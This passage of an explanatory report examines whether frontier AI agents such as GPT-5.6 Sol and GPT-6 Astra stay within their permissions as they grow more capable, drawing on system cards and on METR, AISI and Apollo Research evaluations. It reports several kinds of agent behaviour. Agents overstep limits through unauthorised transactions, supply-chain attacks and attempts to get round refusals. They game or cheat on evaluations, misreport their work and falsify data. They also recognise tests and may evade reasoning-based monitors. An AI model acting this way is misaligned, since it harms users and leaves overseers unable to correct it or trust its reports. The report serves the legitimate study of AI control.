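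Poor memory contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, much as the reasoning models on MathIF lost track of theirs. Training the model to remember its instructions kept it within them for longer, so this added skill improved control.

Overstepping can also distort measurements of capability. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's estimated time horizon therefore depends on how METR scores the attempts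 in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, so Sol would have no clear position on a graph of control against capability. If a tester misses the cheating, a less controllable agent will look more capable.

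The problem affects more than one developer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives a rate of 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The two models come from different companies, so the difference in their rates is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

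### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with Sol on tests of whether an agent respects limits, where lower figures are better.

| What the agent does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a second model's refusal of an action | 5% | 0% |
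| Looks for another way after a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits service during a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows unauthorised instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI made most of these situations difficult on purpose, so the rates are not typical of everyday use. It wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have practised on them. Astra also described its own work more honestly than Sol did. Sol misreported its work in coding tasks four times as often, and it failed ten times as often to disclose that its search tool was unavailable.

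In the office tasks, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy on asking for approval, and in 7.4% with it. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The clear instruction considerably narrowed the gap between the models, and Sol was easier to direct than its rate without the policy suggests.

The same tests covered two other models from the GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra. On a test of professional medical knowledge, Luna scored 55.7, Terra 57.7 and Sol 60.5. In office tasks without the policy, the rate of unwanted outcomes was 19.7% for Luna, 13.5% for Terra and 18.8% for Sol. Overstepping did not rise or fall steadily with ability across these three models, though three are too few to establish a pattern.

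OpenAI's largest comparison of Sol and Astra used 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Both models took over from the same point in each conversation and worked with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. If the flags are independent of one another, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra also had a lower rate of less serious flags (13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for Sol), but it received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

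By contrast, Sol had taken more serious unwanted actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in a similar simulation, according to the security company NeuralTrust, which cited the system card for GPT-5.6.

### Attacks outside the task in AISI's simulations

In late September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

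AISI gave the agent a hard cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in a setting where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's responses, so no attack could reach a real system. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off.

How often Astra attacked targets outside the task depended heavily on how the task was worded. OpenAI's system card reports that it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was allowed. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra was therefore highly steerable by a clear prohibition but poor at inferring one that its instructions left out. Missing what the user intended is still a failure of control, but an attentive user could often prevent it.

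Ambiguity doesn't explain every case. Astra sometimes concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope and went ahead anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated replies.

AISI and OpenAI each gave an agent a cybersecurity task that was too hard for it, but their results suggest opposite conclusions. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden shortcut was a service beside the target, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks. That training may have discouraged shortcuts inside the test environment more than attacks on outside software. OpenAI also counted substantial attacks whether or not they worked, while AISI's 29.2% figure covers only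 completed attacks. Completing an attack takes skill, so this rate could rise with capability even if the agent became no more willing to try.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also fell short in reporting its work to users, and it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

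NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", which includes the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could also continue without asking permission and reach for outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

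This is the clearest report of a developer's model becoming more capable and less controllable. However, all three accounts rely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, and none gives a rate, so the size of the loss of control is unknown. Jain described a trade-off between capability and control, but GPT-6 Astra had improved on Sol in both, so gains in capability do not always reduce control. OpenAI treats the result as a regression and plans to investigate its cause.

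### Longer tasks produce more violations

People give abler agents longer tasks, and this alone increases the number of violations. Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of exceeding its permissions at each step. The chance of at least one violation in a task of n steps is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

The table shows the results of this formula for tasks of different lengths, including results for a newer agent that is half as likely to commit a violation at each step.

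| Agent | Steps per task | Tasks with a violation | Violations per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Older | 500 | 9.5% | 100 |
| Older | 2,000 | 33.0% | 400 |
| Newer, half the rate per step | 500 | 4.9% | 50 |

If the newer agent commits half as many violations per step as the older one but is given 500-step tasks instead of 50-step tasks, violations rise from 10 to 50 per 1,000 tasks. A company that counted only incidents would conclude that control had got worse. Dividing by the number of steps would correct this, but only if the rate per step stays constant. It may not, since OpenAI's models forgot instructions during long runs.

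Wider access has a similar effect. An agent that cannot make payments cannot make an unauthorised one, so it will have a better record than an equally careful agent with a company credit card. OpenAI's coding simulation avoids both problems by giving the two models the same tasks and starting point. But it tests only the last turn of each conversation, and the tasks come from past use, so it cannot show how Astra behaves on the longer work that people will give it.

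Violations can also become rarer and still do more harm in total. *Section 4a*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If harmful actions became half as common but three times as damaging, the expected harm would rise by 50%.

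### Training, test conditions and publication

Successive models also differ in how their developers trained them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the changes for Astra ranged from its pretraining data to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning. Astra's better results therefore show that a developer can raise capability and reduce violations at the same time, but not what the extra capability would have done without the extra safety training. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ in only one respect, as Pan and colleagues did with their small agents.

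Tests without safeguards, including AISI's simulations and most of OpenAI's tests, are useful for judging the model itself but overstate what an ordinary user would encounter. The same caveat applies to an incident in July, when agents in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither of the two models responsible was on sale in the configuration AISI used.

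A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes recognition a less likely explanation for the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a low rate of such remarks could mean that the model is hiding its awareness.

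Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of one task, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence either way.

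Recognising a test could also make an agent behave worse. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws that revealed this. An agent that attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated is less dangerous than the 29.2% figure suggests. However, AISI notes that other companies' models have described real systems as simulated before acting outside their task.

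The automated monitor that judged the coding tasks relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning instead of better conduct. In June, METR had written that far fewer visible faults in future models could increase its concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection. No result on such a test would therefore reassure METR by itself. Tests that count actions, such as payments or attacks on a forbidden service, are less exposed to this problem because their results do not depend on what the model writes about its motives.

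Developers also choose which results to publish and emphasise. OpenAI said in its launch announcement for Astra that, in one test, Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the announcement for leaving out AISI's less favourable findings, although OpenAI included them in the system card. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

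Outside evaluators are not fully independent either. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
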